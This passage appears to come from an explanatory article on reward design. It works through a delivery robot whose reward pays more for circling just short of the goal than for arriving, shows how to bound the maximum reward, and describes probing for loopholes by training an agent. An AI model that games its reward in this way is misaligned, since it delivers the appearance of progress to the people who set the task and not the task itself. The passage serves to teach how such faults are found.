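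The prompts also require every reward to be a weighted sum. The model can therefore gate individual terms, as it did for the package, but it doesn't gate the whole reward. The humanoid still earned reward for standing upright without going anywhere.

### Behaviour that nobody scripted

The repaired delivery reward passed all nine scripts, but it still has a serious loophole. If the robot drives 199 metres and then circles just short of its goal for the remaining 801 seconds, it earns 199 × 1.9 = 378 for the drive. The gate's floor gives it another 0.05 × 1.9 per second for circling, which adds 76. The total is 454, compared with 380 for reaching the goal. Circling earns more than finishing whenever the robot starts to circle beyond about 158 metres.

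None of the scripts combined good driving with circling, and the one that stopped partway did so too early and then parked. The designer can add the missing combination to the list, but an optimiser tries millions of combinations, and no list will cover them all.

Calculating the most that any behaviour can earn is a stronger test. On the clear road, the values of p add up to at most 200, one for each metre of new ground. Over 1,000 seconds, the gate adds up to at most 50 + 0.95 × 200 = 240. The bracket never exceeds 2, so no behaviour can earn more than 480. A bonus of more than 100 for arriving would therefore make the steady drive to the goal worth more than any episode that ends without arriving. But the robot could still circle first and arrive at the last moment. Removing the floor once the robot can drive solves both problems, because circling then earns nothing.

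Even this limit holds only if the progress measure works as intended. If a simulator fault lets the robot jump forward, or an error in its position estimate counts as new ground, the calculation no longer describes what the agent can earn.

The designer can also search for loopholes by blocking the last metre of the route and training an agent on the same reward to see how much it can earn without finishing. In this example, a good optimiser should get close to 454, which would reveal the fault. A low result is weaker evidence, because a longer run or a different algorithm might still earn more.
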